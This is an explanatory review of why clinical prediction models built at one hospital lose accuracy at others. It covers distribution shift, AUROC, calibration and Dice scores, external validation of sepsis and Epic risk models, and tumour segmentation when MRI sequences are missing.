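# Why site-specific deep-learning models generalise poorly to new clinical settings: fixed inputs, small datasets and the cost of retraining

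## How clinical models are built, tested and moved between hospitals

A clinical prediction model uses information about a patient to estimate how likely the patient is to have a disease, how likely some event is in the coming hours or years, or, for a scan, where a diseased area begins and ends. Doctors have used simple models, such as points scores and regression equations, for decades. Many newer models use deep learning, in which developers fit a neural network with a very large number of adjustable weights to past examples. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, report more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and more than 600 for predicting the course of covid-19, but note that hospitals routinely use very few. They say much of this is because developers often fail to test a model properly in the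 patients and settings it is meant for.

Most deep-learning models for intensive care come from a single hospital, according to *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023). Such models are site-specific, where a site is a hospital or health system with its own patients, equipment, records and working practices. When a second hospital installs one of these models, the model often performs worse than it did at the first, and sometimes it cannot run as intended.

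### From past patients to a prediction

Nearly all of these models are built by supervised learning, which needs past cases with known answers. *Challenges for machine learning in clinical translation of big data imaging studies* (Dinsdale, Bluemke and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure for medical images. Developers gather inputs (x) and correct answers, or labels (y). They choose a network, which is a function f(x; W) with weights W, and run the examples through it. A loss function measures how far each prediction is from its label. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to that error, and the software then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. After many rounds, the developers freeze the weights, and f can then make a prediction for any new x.

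The network learns all its medicine from pairs of inputs (x) and labels (y), which the training hospital shapes. The hospital supplies the patients, its routines determine which inputs exist, and its staff produce the labels. Someone there also chooses the score at which the model raises an alarm.

Outlining a brain tumour on MRI is one example of a task for clinical models. The Brain Tumor Segmentation Challenge (BraTS), a competition that began in 2012, provides well-known public data for this task. *BraTS orchestrator* (2025) describes each case as having four MRI sequences, which are types of image that show tissue with different contrast: T1, T1 after injection of a contrast agent, T2, and FLAIR, a T2 variant that suppresses the signal from fluid. Each case also has a mask in which experts have marked the tumour. For gliomas after treatment, *The 2024 Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS)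 Challenge* (2024) asked competitors to find four regions: the tissue that takes up contrast agent, the tumour core that does not, the surrounding area that is bright on FLAIR, and the cavity left by surgery. A typical network takes all four images as one stack in a set order, and the filters in its first layer have separate weights for each sequence. The network then labels every voxel, the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel.

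Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that a network trained on the masks learns to copy one team's way of drawing them rather than the true anatomy. They also give the example of a model built from scans of mostly older patients on a high-resolution 3-tesla research scanner, then used in a clinic with ordinary 1.5-tesla machines. The image quality, the patients' brains and the mix of tumours all differ between the two settings.

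A sepsis alert works on the same principle but uses different data. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis*, built a deep-learning model at Duke University's hospital from 42,979 admissions between October 2014 and December 2015. The model uses 86 variables from the electronic record: demographics, earlier illnesses, vital signs, drugs given and laboratory results. A statistical component estimates values between irregular measurements. Every hour, a recurrent neural network, a type suited to sequences, scores the chance of sepsis within the next four hours.

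Medicine has no gold standard for sepsis, so the Duke team had to choose a definition for its labels. The team counted a patient as septic if the patient had two or more signs of systemic inflammation (such as a fever or a fast pulse), an order for a blood culture and at least one sign of organ failure. Because doctors decide when to order a culture, a hospital whose doctors order them more sparingly would label the same patients differently.

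A score also has no effect until someone sets the cut-off above which it triggers an alert, and the Duke team considered this in terms of workload. At three alerts an hour, or 72 a day, the model caught 10.5 of the 17.9 daily sepsis cases (59%) before they met the definition, and about one alert in seven was correct.

Cut-offs transfer poorly between hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial product used at hundreds of hospitals, at four US health systems. The model uses decision trees rather than deep learning, but the cut-off problem is the same. All four systems had tuned the model on their own past patients, yet the score that identified 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. With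 Emory's cut-off, Michigan would have identified fewer than 60% of its cases.

### Testing a model and scoring the result

Developers first test a model on data from the hospital where it was trained. In this step, called internal validation, they hold back some patients' records or repeatedly resample the data, then check the model's predictions on patients who weren't used to fit it. This exposes overfitting, where the weights reflect chance patterns in the training data. Collins and colleagues stress that a random split of one hospital's records is still not an independent test, because both parts come from the same source.

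External validation uses patients from a hospital that supplied no training data. Some writers, including Mansmann and Ön (2025) in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, also count patients from a later period at the same hospital. This is a looser usage, since equipment and working practices may have changed very little in between. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, say that testers must apply the model as it stands, without refitting it, and that the new dataset must contain the information the model needs to run.

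Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. Both depend on the cut-off. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on the cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, which the nurses answering them will notice.

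A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. Among patients given a 10% risk, for example, about 10% should have the outcome. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Riley and colleagues applied a model for death within 30 days of a heart attack, fitted to 2,188 trial patients from the western United States, to the trial's other 38,642 patients. The AUROC was 0.81 and the total number of predicted deaths was almost exactly right, but risk estimates above 20% were too high.

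For outlines the usual measure is the Dice score. If A is the area that the model marks and B the area that the expert marks, *A Comprehensive Survey of Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) gives it as

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

or twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two sizes, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines. Suppose the model marks 100 voxels, the expert marks 80, and 60 are common to both. The score is 120/180, or 0.67. An error of a few voxels costs a small tumour far more than a large one, and *Metrics reloaded* (2022) advises against using the score where structures vary greatly in size.

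A model's measured performance also depends on whether it is evaluated by hospital stay or by individual prediction, so two hospitals' figures are comparable only if both used the same method. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the Epic model, this time without local tuning, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When they judged each stay by its highest score (for septic patients, the highest in the eight hours before onset), the AUROC was 0.86. When they assessed the predictions hour by hour, the average AUROC was 0.62.

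### How the data of two hospitals can differ

Let p(x,y) be the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, meaning how often each combination of the two occurs among a hospital's patients. It factors in two ways:

p(x,y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

Here p(x) is the mix of patients as described by the inputs, and p(y|x) is the risk of the outcome for a patient with given inputs. In the other factorisation, p(y) is the prevalence of the outcome, and p(x|y) is how patients with and without the disease appear in the data. Distribution shift is any difference in p(x,y) between the data used to build a model and the data it is used on. How much a shift harms the model's performance depends on which of these factors change.

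Suppose the disease is rarer at the new hospital but looks the same in those who have it. Then p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not. Sensitivity is a proportion among the sick only and specificity a proportion among the healthy only, so neither moves, and the AUROC stays where it was. PPV mixes the two groups, and it does move:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

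If a model has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and 10% of 1,000 patients have the disease, it flags 80 of the 100 sick patients and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy ones. 80 of its 170 alerts are therefore correct, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 47%. At a hospital where 2% of 1,000 patients have the disease, the same model flags 16 of the 20 sick patients and 98 of the 980 healthy ones, so only 16 of its 114 alerts are correct and its PPV falls to 14%. Calibration also worsens, because a program that still displays "47%" beside each alert now overstates the risk more than threefold.

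These numbers are realistic. In the Boston data, Tuttle and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 62%, a specificity of 87.6% and sepsis in 3.3% of stays. The formula then gives a PPV of 14.5%, which matches the one they found and means about six false alerts for every true one. Prevalence can also shift within a single hospital. At Duke, sepsis occurred in 19.0% of the admissions used to develop the model but in 6.4% of a later group, in which Bedoya and colleagues included everyone who came to the emergency department, admitted or not.

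A change in patient mix has nearly the opposite effect. p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same, so a patient with given inputs has the same risk at either hospital. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has only two outputs, 10% and 50%. If half the patients fall in each group, the AUROC is 0.74. At a referral centre where nine in ten patients belong to the 50% group, it drops to 0.57 because there are fewer low-risk patients to tell apart from the rest, although every predicted risk is still correct. A different change in mix could have raised the AUROC.

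Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proves both results. The calibration guarantee holds only if the model was perfectly calibrated to begin with and the new hospital has no kind of patient that the training data lacked. He also proposes a rule for telling which case to expect. Hospitals differ in p(x) for prognosis, where inputs such as age and cholesterol help cause the outcome, and in p(y) for diagnosis, where the disease causes the findings.

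Data on 342 cardiovascular models and 1,170 external validations give the rule some support. The variance of the change in AUROC was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts, but only 11 of the models were diagnostic and the data did not include calibration. Real models also mix causes with symptoms, and reviews of diagnostic models find that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence, so the two pure cases are best treated as approximations.

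The worst case is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, so that the same inputs carry a different risk. For example, two centres may outline tumours by different rules, or a hospital may order a fixed set of tests whenever staff suspect infection, so that the presence of those tests predicts sepsis there but has little predictive value elsewhere. None of the measures is safe in this case, and Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy for differing labels other than tedious relabelling.

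| What changes at the new hospital | What stays the same | Sensitivity, specificity, AUROC | PPV | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | How sick and healthy patients appear in the data | Unchanged | Changes | Changes |
| Patient mix | Risk for given inputs | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall | Unchanged if perfect at the start |
| Relation between inputs and outcome | Neither of these | Can change | Can change | Can change |

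The same reasoning applies to the Dice score, although the theorems do not cover it. The average Dice score can fall at a new hospital because its patients have smaller tumours or because its radiologists draw tumour boundaries differently.

Differences between scanners are harder to classify. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) classifies them as a change in p(x) alone. Castro and colleagues put them in a separate category, because the same anatomy produces a different image on a different scanner. Their approach seems safer, because p(y|x) also changes if a shade of grey that indicated tumour on one scanner indicates healthy tissue on another. The classification matters in practice because, according to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), methods that correct for scanner effects fail when the real difference is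 prevalence.

### The assumption of identical hospitals

Installing a single-hospital model unchanged at another hospital relies on the assumption, spelled out by Rockenschaub and colleagues, that future patients will come from a hospital just like the one in the training data, so that p(x,y) is the same in both places. Researchers have known for a long time that it is not. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) traces the problem to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease and it failed on outside data. Bruce and Yarnall then compared three sites and attributed such failures to differing conditional probabilities. About twenty years later, Tim de Dombal doubted that he could ever design a diagnostic program from one site's data that would work at others. Deep learning has not solved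 the problem and may have made it worse, since a more flexible model can exploit more of what is peculiar to one hospital.

A steady AUROC at a new hospital does not show that the assumption held, because the patients there may be easier to rank by risk. Rockenschaub and colleagues therefore recommend training a second model on the new hospital's data to find out what performance was achievable there. One of their sepsis models seemed to transfer between two US datasets without loss, but it performed worse than the locally trained model.

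Where the assumption fails, a hospital has to deal with fixed inputs, scarce data and repeated retraining. A network built for four MRI sequences or 86 record variables needs all of them, in the right order and format. Riley and colleagues observe that most existing models come with no instructions for handling a missing value. A hospital that tries to build a replacement from local data has too few labelled cases. Dinsdale and colleagues note that the 2020 BraTS training set had 369 patients, compared with 1,281,167 images in ImageNet, the collection of everyday photographs that computer-vision researchers use to develop many of their methods.

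Retraining and retesting must be repeated at every new hospital. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested Duke's sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, in a new setting, the community emergency departments of Summa Health. Updating the model is awkward even at Duke, because when its alerts prompt doctors to treat patients who never develop sepsis, they change the records that the next version would learn from. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* leaves this feedback loop to future work.

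## How much performance is lost at new hospitals

Several teams have estimated this loss by comparing the internal and external validation scores of published models that have both. The typical model loses a few hundredths of AUROC, but some lose most of their advantage over chance, and a few score higher at the new hospital than at the original one.

### Intensive care

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) is the largest count for intensive care. It covers 572 studies, published up to December 2023, of models that predict death, sepsis, kidney injury and other acute deterioration from routine records. Only 84 (14.7%) included external validation, though the share grew from 7% in 2018 to about 24% by 2023.

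In the 82 of those 84 studies that reported AUROC, it fell by an average of 0.037 (95% credible interval 0.027 to 0.052). A model that scores 0.85 at its original hospital would therefore score about 0.81 at a new one. Because an AUROC of 0.5 is chance, the model would have lost roughly a tenth of its ability to rank patients. Individual results ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391, which would bring even a perfect model down to 0.61. AUROC fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of the validated studies and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%.

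About half of the studies (49.5%) lost more than 0.05, so the median loss was about 0.05, which is worse than the average. This is probably because the average gives more weight to large studies, while the 49.5% figure counts all studies equally. The review defines machine learning as any automated statistical method, so its figures cover regression equations and decision trees as well as deep learning.

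### Radiology

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviews only deep-learning algorithms. It covers 86 that make a diagnosis from an image, about half of them from chest images. 81% of the algorithms performed worse on external data than on internal data, and 49% lost at least 0.05, including 24% that lost at least 0.10. *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, a trade-press account of the review in AuntMinnie, reports that 46.5% changed by less than 0.05 in either direction and four algorithms gained 0.05 or more.

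These shares are close to those for intensive care, even though the inputs are different. Yu and colleagues looked for study characteristics that went with a larger loss and found none. This may be partly because the studies covered such varied body parts, diseases and performance measures that the team could not calculate a pooled average. They also advise caution about the algorithms that improved, because they suspect that some training data had leaked into the test set or that the outside patients were unrepresentative.

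A broader review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, covers 535 deep-learning papers from 2015 to 2019, many of them about outlining structures rather than diagnosis. In the 77 that allowed a direct comparison, performance fell by 6% on average, ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

Newer reviews have not changed this picture much. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) screened 318 records from 2022 to 2025 and rejected 211 because they had no external validation. Only six studies met all the criteria. The median fall in AUROC was about 0.03, but performance at a fixed cut-off can still worsen considerably. When a model that detects neck fractures on CT was tested on older trauma patients, its sensitivity held steady (85% before, 86% after), but its specificity dropped from 94% to 70%, so it flagged 30 of every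 100 patients without a fracture instead of 6. The test included only 50 patients with a fracture and 50 without.

Two 2026 reviews of single diseases found only small average differences between internal and external validation. *Magnetic Resonance Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Prostate Cancer Biochemical Recurrence* found a pooled AUROC of 0.86 in internal tests and 0.84 in external ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* found a pooled sensitivity of 0.92 for studies with only internal validation and 0.90 for those with external validation. However, the 95% prediction interval for the second figure, the range in which a further study's result should fall, runs from 0.32 to 0.99. The pooled figure is therefore of almost no use for predicting how well a lupus model would work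 at a particular hospital.

In Parkinson's disease, the loss seems to depend on the type of input. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* reports that models using brain scans or EEG mostly kept their accuracy on outside data, losing a few percentage points at worst. One speech model's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.78. A handwriting model's balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% on languages missing from its training data. Speech and handwriting depend on the patient's language and schooling, so these larger losses are not surprising.

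Newer models also show little sign of transferring better. For models that predict how oesophageal cancer responds to treatment, *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* found that internal AUROCs rose slightly between 2019 and 2026 while external ones fell slightly. The external trend is based on only 16 test sets, so it is weak evidence of a real decline.

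### Epic's risk scores at many hospitals

In all of these reviews, each model was tested at a different set of hospitals, so it is hard to tell whether a poor result is due to the model or the hospital. Models from Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to about 41% of the US inpatient market, allow a cleaner comparison because many hospitals run the same one. Epic trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals, and customers can use them unchanged or adapt them to local data.

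Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, pooled 22 studies with more than 2.3 million patients. For five models there was more than one study:

| Epic model | Pooled AUROC | Lowest and highest single result | Epic's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 | 0.80 |
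| Sepsis Model, version 1 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 | 0.76 to 0.83 (interval only) |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 | 0.73 |
| End-of-Life Care Index | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 | 0.77 |

These results show how a fixed model's performance changes when the hospital changes. Not all of the models use deep learning, and the results can't show whether neural networks lose more or less performance than simpler methods. But the causes of the loss, such as different patients and different testing and recording practices, would also affect a neural network trained on the same records.

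The first sepsis model performed well below its advertised level. Most of the data come from nine hospitals in a single US network, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. It was lowest at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common (about 12% of admissions) and highest at the two where it was least common (under 5%). A difference in prevalence alone does not change AUROC, so the hospitals must have differed in some other way too. Those with a lot of sepsis may also treat many very ill patients without it, whom the model cannot easily distinguish from septic patients. Tuttle and colleagues report a wider range, 0.47 to 0.83, across published validations of this model.

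At the University of Michigan, researchers evaluated the model twice with the same alert cut-off. In 2021 it caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. In 2024 it caught 38% of cases, and 8% of its alerts were correct, in a group where sepsis was less common. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* notes that calibration was also poor in the 2021 evaluation.

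Patel and colleagues suggest overfitting, different patients and changes over time as reasons for the gap between Epic's figures and theirs. Scoring could also explain part of the gap, since the vendor and an outside team may have differed in whether they scored whole hospital stays or hourly predictions. Version 2, which hospitals tune on their own records, reached between 0.82 and 0.92 at the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied.

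The Deterioration Index, which predicts an unplanned move to intensive care or death on the ward, lost much less performance. Its pooled score of 0.79 almost equals Epic's 0.80, but scores at seven hospitals in one study ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. The lowest score overall, 0.63, came from a group of 500 covid-19 patients, although two other covid-19 groups scored about 0.80.

In the intensive-care review, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues found that models of death lost about as much performance as models of all other outcomes, with a difference of 0.003 and an interval that includes zero. The review therefore doesn't support the idea that the two Epic models differ because deaths and transfers are recorded directly, whereas sepsis depends on a definition that researchers choose. The reason for the difference remains open, because there are only three studies of the sepsis model and seven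 of the deterioration score.

### Models that transferred well

Duke's Sepsis Watch is the best-known deep-learning model to have kept its performance in a different health system. It was trained on data from a university hospital in North Carolina, whereas Summa Health is a community system in Ohio. Valan and colleagues applied the model to 205,005 visits to Summa's four emergency departments, two in hospitals and two freestanding, in 2020 and 2021. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960.

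Whether the model performed worse at Summa than at Duke depends on which Duke figure is used. The preprint *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* (2024) gives three AUROCs for Duke: 0.882 from internal validation, 0.943 from a later group of patients, and 0.83 in the discussion. The overall AUROC at Summa was 0.92, which is 0.04 higher than the first, 0.02 lower than the second and 0.09 higher than the third. The later Duke group is probably the fairest comparison because, like the Summa group, it included everyone who came to the emergency department. By that comparison, the model performed slightly worse at Summa.

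Several features of the design made the test easier than a real installation. The team labelled sepsis at Summa by Duke's definition, so they did not test the model against a different hospital's definition. They counted an alert as correct if sepsis followed within 12 hours, whereas the original model's target was four hours. The study was retrospective, so no nurse or doctor at Summa acted on an alert. It also did not compare the model with one trained locally or report calibration. Most of the team came from Duke or from Cohere Med, a company that, Valan and colleagues disclose, holds a licence to software written by several of the Duke authors.

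A model with a high AUROC can still be of little use to the people who answer its alerts. Valan and colleagues chose a cut-off for each department so that 20% of alerts would be correct. The model caught 76% of sepsis cases at the largest department but only 27% at the standalone one in Green, which had the highest AUROC of the four, 0.960. A plausible reason is that a standalone department sees many patients with minor complaints. These patients are easy to rank below the septic ones, which raises the AUROC, but there are so many of them that even a low rate of false alarms produces far more false alarms than true ones.

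A second success comes from South Korea. In *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained three deep-learning models and two simpler ones, XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) and logistic regression, on admissions to a hospital near Seoul. They then tested all five at a second Korean hospital and on MIMIC-IV, a public set of intensive-care records from Boston. Each model had three versions, which predicted kidney injury at onset, 48 hours ahead or 72 hours ahead.

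At onset, the deep models scored 0.956 to 0.963 in Boston, compared with 0.686 for XGBoost and 0.630 for logistic regression. Their advantage was less clear at the second Korean hospital, where the best deep model, a transformer, scored 0.912, but the convolutional network scored 0.818, slightly below XGBoost's 0.824. At 72 hours, the advantage had mostly disappeared. XGBoost outperformed all three deep models at the second Korean hospital, and in Boston only the transformer, at 0.713, scored higher than XGBoost, at 0.673.

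The large gap in Boston should be interpreted cautiously. A version that works at the moment of onset can use everything in the record up to the diagnosis, which Lee and colleagues describe as detection rather than prevention. Patients with kidney injury also had to have stayed at least 96 hours, while the others had to have stayed only 24, and the median stay in the Boston data was 1.6 days. A long record was therefore a sign of kidney injury, and two of the deep models could have used it because they take in the time of every measurement.

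No one has shown that the models used this clue. It would be weaker at 72 hours, when the injured patients' records stop three days earlier. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that there are fewer signs of injury to detect three days ahead. The transformer scored higher in Boston (0.962) than at the hospital where it was trained (0.924), but the Boston sample was unusual. According to Lee and colleagues, kidney injury affects more than half of intensive-care patients, yet only 4.9% of this sample had it, because the selection rules excluded people who developed it soon after admission. The study is good evidence that deep models can transfer, but it would be unwise to rely on the size of their lead.

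### Why the averages may mislead

All these averages cover only models with published tests at other hospitals, which in intensive care means about one in seven. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues note that researchers who aim to build a transferable model are more likely to test it elsewhere. If so, the untested majority would lose more than 0.037. Patel and colleagues similarly worry that unflattering results go unpublished.

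Another bias works in the opposite direction, making the loss from moving to a new hospital look larger than it is. When a study compared several algorithms, the intensive-care review recorded the one with the best internal score. That algorithm's lead is usually due partly to luck, which does not carry over to new data. Some of the measured loss would therefore have appeared even on new patients from the same hospital.

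The tests also lack variety. Some version of MIMIC, a database from one hospital in Boston, appears in 67 of the 84 validated intensive-care studies. Of these studies, 36 used only MIMIC and eICU, a US database from several hospitals. Much of what the field knows about transfer therefore comes from moving models into or out of one American hospital. As Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues say, a German hospital would learn more from tests at other German hospitals, even if the model later did badly somewhere with fewer resources.

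AUROC also depends on the patient mix, so the drop in score at a new hospital does not show how much of the loss is due to the model itself. For example, Epic's End-of-Life Care Index had an AUROC of 0.82 among older adults in general but 0.73 among people with metastatic cancer, who are at much higher risk as a group.

The size of this effect is visible in Tan, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*. They took a recurrent network for predicting septic shock and trained one copy on Boston data and another on data from Amsterdam. Each copy then went to the other city:

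| Training data | AUROC at home | AUROC in the other city | AUROC of the model trained there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Amsterdam | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

By the usual subtraction, the Boston model lost 0.06 in Amsterdam. But the Amsterdam patients were easier to rank, and a model trained on them scored 0.12 higher than the Boston model, so the subtraction missed half of the shortfall. It overstated the shortfall for the Amsterdam model, which seemed to lose 0.29 in Boston but scored only 0.23 below the local model there. The estimate for the Boston model in Amsterdam is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.85) because Amsterdam had few cases of septic shock. Very few of the studies behind the averages include a local model, so the averages can't be corrected for this error.

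A model can also become useless at a new hospital while its AUROC stays high. In the 2019 PhysioNet Challenge, an open competition to predict sepsis, the models' AUROCs fell only mildly at a hospital not used in training. The organisers also scored whether predictions came at a useful time, between 12 hours before the onset of sepsis and 3 hours after it. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues report that, on this measure, the models did worse at the new hospital than making no predictions.

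Calibration is the largest gap in the evidence. Most of the Epic studies did not report it, so Patel and colleagues could not include it in their analysis. Lee and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 or 0). When they corrected the probabilities with data from each hospital, the deep models' Brier scores fell by 76% to 94%, so the original probabilities were far off. The threshold chosen in Korea also worked poorly in Boston, where the 72-hour transformer caught 98% of kidney injuries but flagged 93% of the patients who never had one.

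## Imaging models when a required scan is missing

A tumour-outlining network cannot run on patients at a new hospital unless they have the same MRI sequences as its training patients. Many patients don't have them all. Some hospitals leave a sequence out to save scanner time, some patients cannot receive contrast agent, and others move during the scan. *Brain tumour segmentation with incomplete imaging data* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2023) cites motion artefacts in 7.5% of outpatient and 29.4% of inpatient MRI studies.

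### Why the network needs every scan

The requirement comes from the first layer. Each filter in that layer looks at a small block of voxels in all the scans at once and computes a weighted sum:

h(v) = b + Σ_c Σ_u w_c(u) x_c(v + u)

Here x_c is the scan in channel c, v is the voxel at the centre of the block, u runs over the block, w_c holds the weights for that channel, and b is a constant. With 32 filters of 3 × 3 × 3 voxels, each of the four sequences has its own 864 weights, for a total of 3,456. Hoffmann, Zöllei and Dalca (2025), in *Deep infant brain segmentation from multi-contrast MRI*, point out that this design ties the number of inputs to the network's parameters, both during and after training.

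If a patient has no FLAIR scan, the software receives three channels instead of the four it requires, and it stops. Putting a second copy of the T2 scan in the FLAIR channel would let it run, but the network would apply weights fitted to images with dark fluid to an image with bright fluid. The usual solution is to fill the empty channel with zeros.

Zero already has a meaning, however. Before a scan enters the network, the software normalises it, typically by subtracting the scan's mean brightness μ and dividing by the standard deviation σ:

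z = (x − μ) / σ

A voxel of average brightness therefore has the value 0. Eijgelaar, Visser and colleagues (2020) note in *Robust Deep Learning–based Segmentation of Glioblastoma on Routine Clinical MRI Scans* that a channel full of zeros corresponds to a scan at mean intensity throughout. Nothing in the channel indicates that the scan is absent.

Suppose, for example, that a network marks a voxel as swollen tissue when FLAIR + 0.5 × T2 exceeds 1.5. A voxel two standard deviations brighter than average on both scans scores 3, so the network marks it. If zeros replace the FLAIR values, the voxel scores 1 and the network misses it, although the T2 scan is just as abnormal. A rule fitted without FLAIR, such as "T2 exceeds 1", would have marked it.

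In *BMDS-Net*, Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2026) describe the zeroed channel as providing no evidence, and say that a standard network cannot shift its reliance to the other sequences. The toy example suggests that the effect can be worse, because swelling is bright on FLAIR and a uniformly grey FLAIR scan therefore counts as evidence against swelling.

### A public-data model on six hospitals' scans

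Eijgelaar and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this loss of accuracy. They trained DeepMedic, a convolutional network, to outline the tumour core using scans from 93 glioblastoma patients in BraTS and a related public archive, all of whom had four MRI sequences. The median Dice score was 0.81 on 18 held-out patients from the same public data, but 0.49 on 168 patients from six hospitals in Europe and the United States.

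Every patient in the hospital collection had a contrast-enhanced T1 scan, but 345 of the 634 (54%) lacked at least one of the other three sequences. Among the test patients, the median was 0.65 for those with all four sequences and 0.095 for those missing at least one. At one hospital, where a large share of patients had neither T2 nor FLAIR, the median was 0.01.

Missing scans cannot explain the whole loss. Patients with every scan still scored 0.16 below the public test patients, half the overall gap of 0.32. This split is rough, because differences between medians do not add up exactly and the missing scans were concentrated in two hospitals that may have differed in other ways. The clinical scans came from 21 scanner models, with slices from 0.5 to 6 mm thick. The reference outlines also left out non-enhancing tumour, which the BraTS outlines included, so some of the apparent error was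 a difference in labelling.

A second experiment isolates the effect of the missing scans better. Eijgelaar and colleagues took 20 patients from one hospital, all with complete scans, and blanked the sequences in every combination:

| Sequences blanked | Median Dice score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.53 |
| T1 | 0.66 |
| T2 | 0.30 |
| FLAIR | 0.13 |
| T1 and FLAIR | 0.41 |
| T2 and FLAIR | 0.03 |
| T1, T2 and FLAIR | 0.16 |

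Blanking FLAIR alone therefore reduced performance by 0.40 in the same patients. Eijgelaar and colleagues attribute the largest differences in their study to missing sequences, and this table supports that explanation.

Much of the failure must come from weights that were not trained on that combination of inputs, and lost information is not the main problem. The model did better without T1 than with it, and better with both T1 and FLAIR blank than with only FLAIR blank, even though removing a scan cannot add information about the tumour. The raters had also drawn the tumour core on the contrast-enhanced scan, which the network always received. When the team added patients from five of the hospitals to the training data, including patients with incomplete scans, the median rose to about 0.85 for both complete and incomplete cases.

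### Glioblastoma with and without FLAIR

Öchsner, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), in *A single model for glioblastoma segmentation with and without T2-FLAIR*, measured how much of the loss comes from the missing information and how much from the network's dependence on a full set of scans. They used nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation network that configures itself for each dataset. They trained it on 848 patients from BraTS 2021, excluding all those from the University of Pennsylvania, and tested it on 403 patients from that university.

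The team trained one version normally on all four sequences. For another, they replaced the FLAIR channel with zeros in a random 35% of training samples. They also trained a dedicated network that takes only T1, contrast-enhanced T1 and T2. As an outside comparison, they ran TumorSynth, a model designed for brain scans of any contrast and resolution.

| Model | Whole tumour, FLAIR present | Whole tumour, FLAIR blank | Enhancing tumour, FLAIR blank | Mean volume error, FLAIR blank |
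|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary four-sequence | 0.955 | 0.604 | 0.924 | −45.6 mL |
| FLAIR blanked in 35% of training | 0.956 | 0.926 | 0.935 | +0.8 mL |
| Dedicated three-sequence | Cannot use FLAIR | 0.935 | 0.936 | +0.8 mL |
| TumorSynth | 0.902 | 0.884 | 0.693 | +3.2 mL |

The first three columns of figures are median Dice scores. Without FLAIR, the ordinary model's whole-tumour score fell by 0.35, and the model underestimated tumour volume by 45.6 mL on average. Its estimates for individual patients typically ranged from 108 mL too small to 17 mL too large. Boundary error, measured as the distance within which 95% of the outline's points lie, grew from 1.7 mm to 17.2 mm.

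Nearly all of the missing volume was oedema, the swelling around the tumour. The enhancing tumour hardly changed, because it shows up mainly on the contrast-enhanced T1 scan. A hospital that checked only the enhancing tumour would not notice the error, although oedema matters for planning radiotherapy.

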